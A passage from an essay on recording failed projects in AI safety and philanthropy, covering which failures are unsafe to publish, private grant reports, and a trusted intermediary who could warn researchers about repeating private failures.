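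Lessons about running an organisation probably last longer than lessons about techniques. For example, depending on one donor was dangerous in 2015 and still is. The record of a failed technique should include the model, the budget and the date, so that others can judge whether the technique is worth trying again.

### Failures that are unsafe to publish

Some failures shouldn't be made fully public. A report on why a safety method failed may explain how to defeat it while companies still rely on it. It may also help people build more powerful AI, as MIRI feared its own research might. Policy groups may need to protect the officials they spoke to, and grantees may want privacy. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, and that 52 grantees, about one in six, asked for no public report.

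It's often possible to publish a project's outcome without the details. Sempere's table does this, and EA Funds plans to leave private grants out of its public database but count them in its totals. A register could record that a project ran from 2017 to 2020 and that its leaders thought it had failed, which is roughly what outsiders know about MIRI's undisclosed research.

That would be enough to correct a success rate, but another team could still repeat the same mistake. To prevent this, someone trusted by both sides could read the private reports and warn researchers who are about to try something similar. The arrangement would depend heavily on that person's judgement, since outsiders couldn't check whether a warning was sound or had put someone off a good idea.
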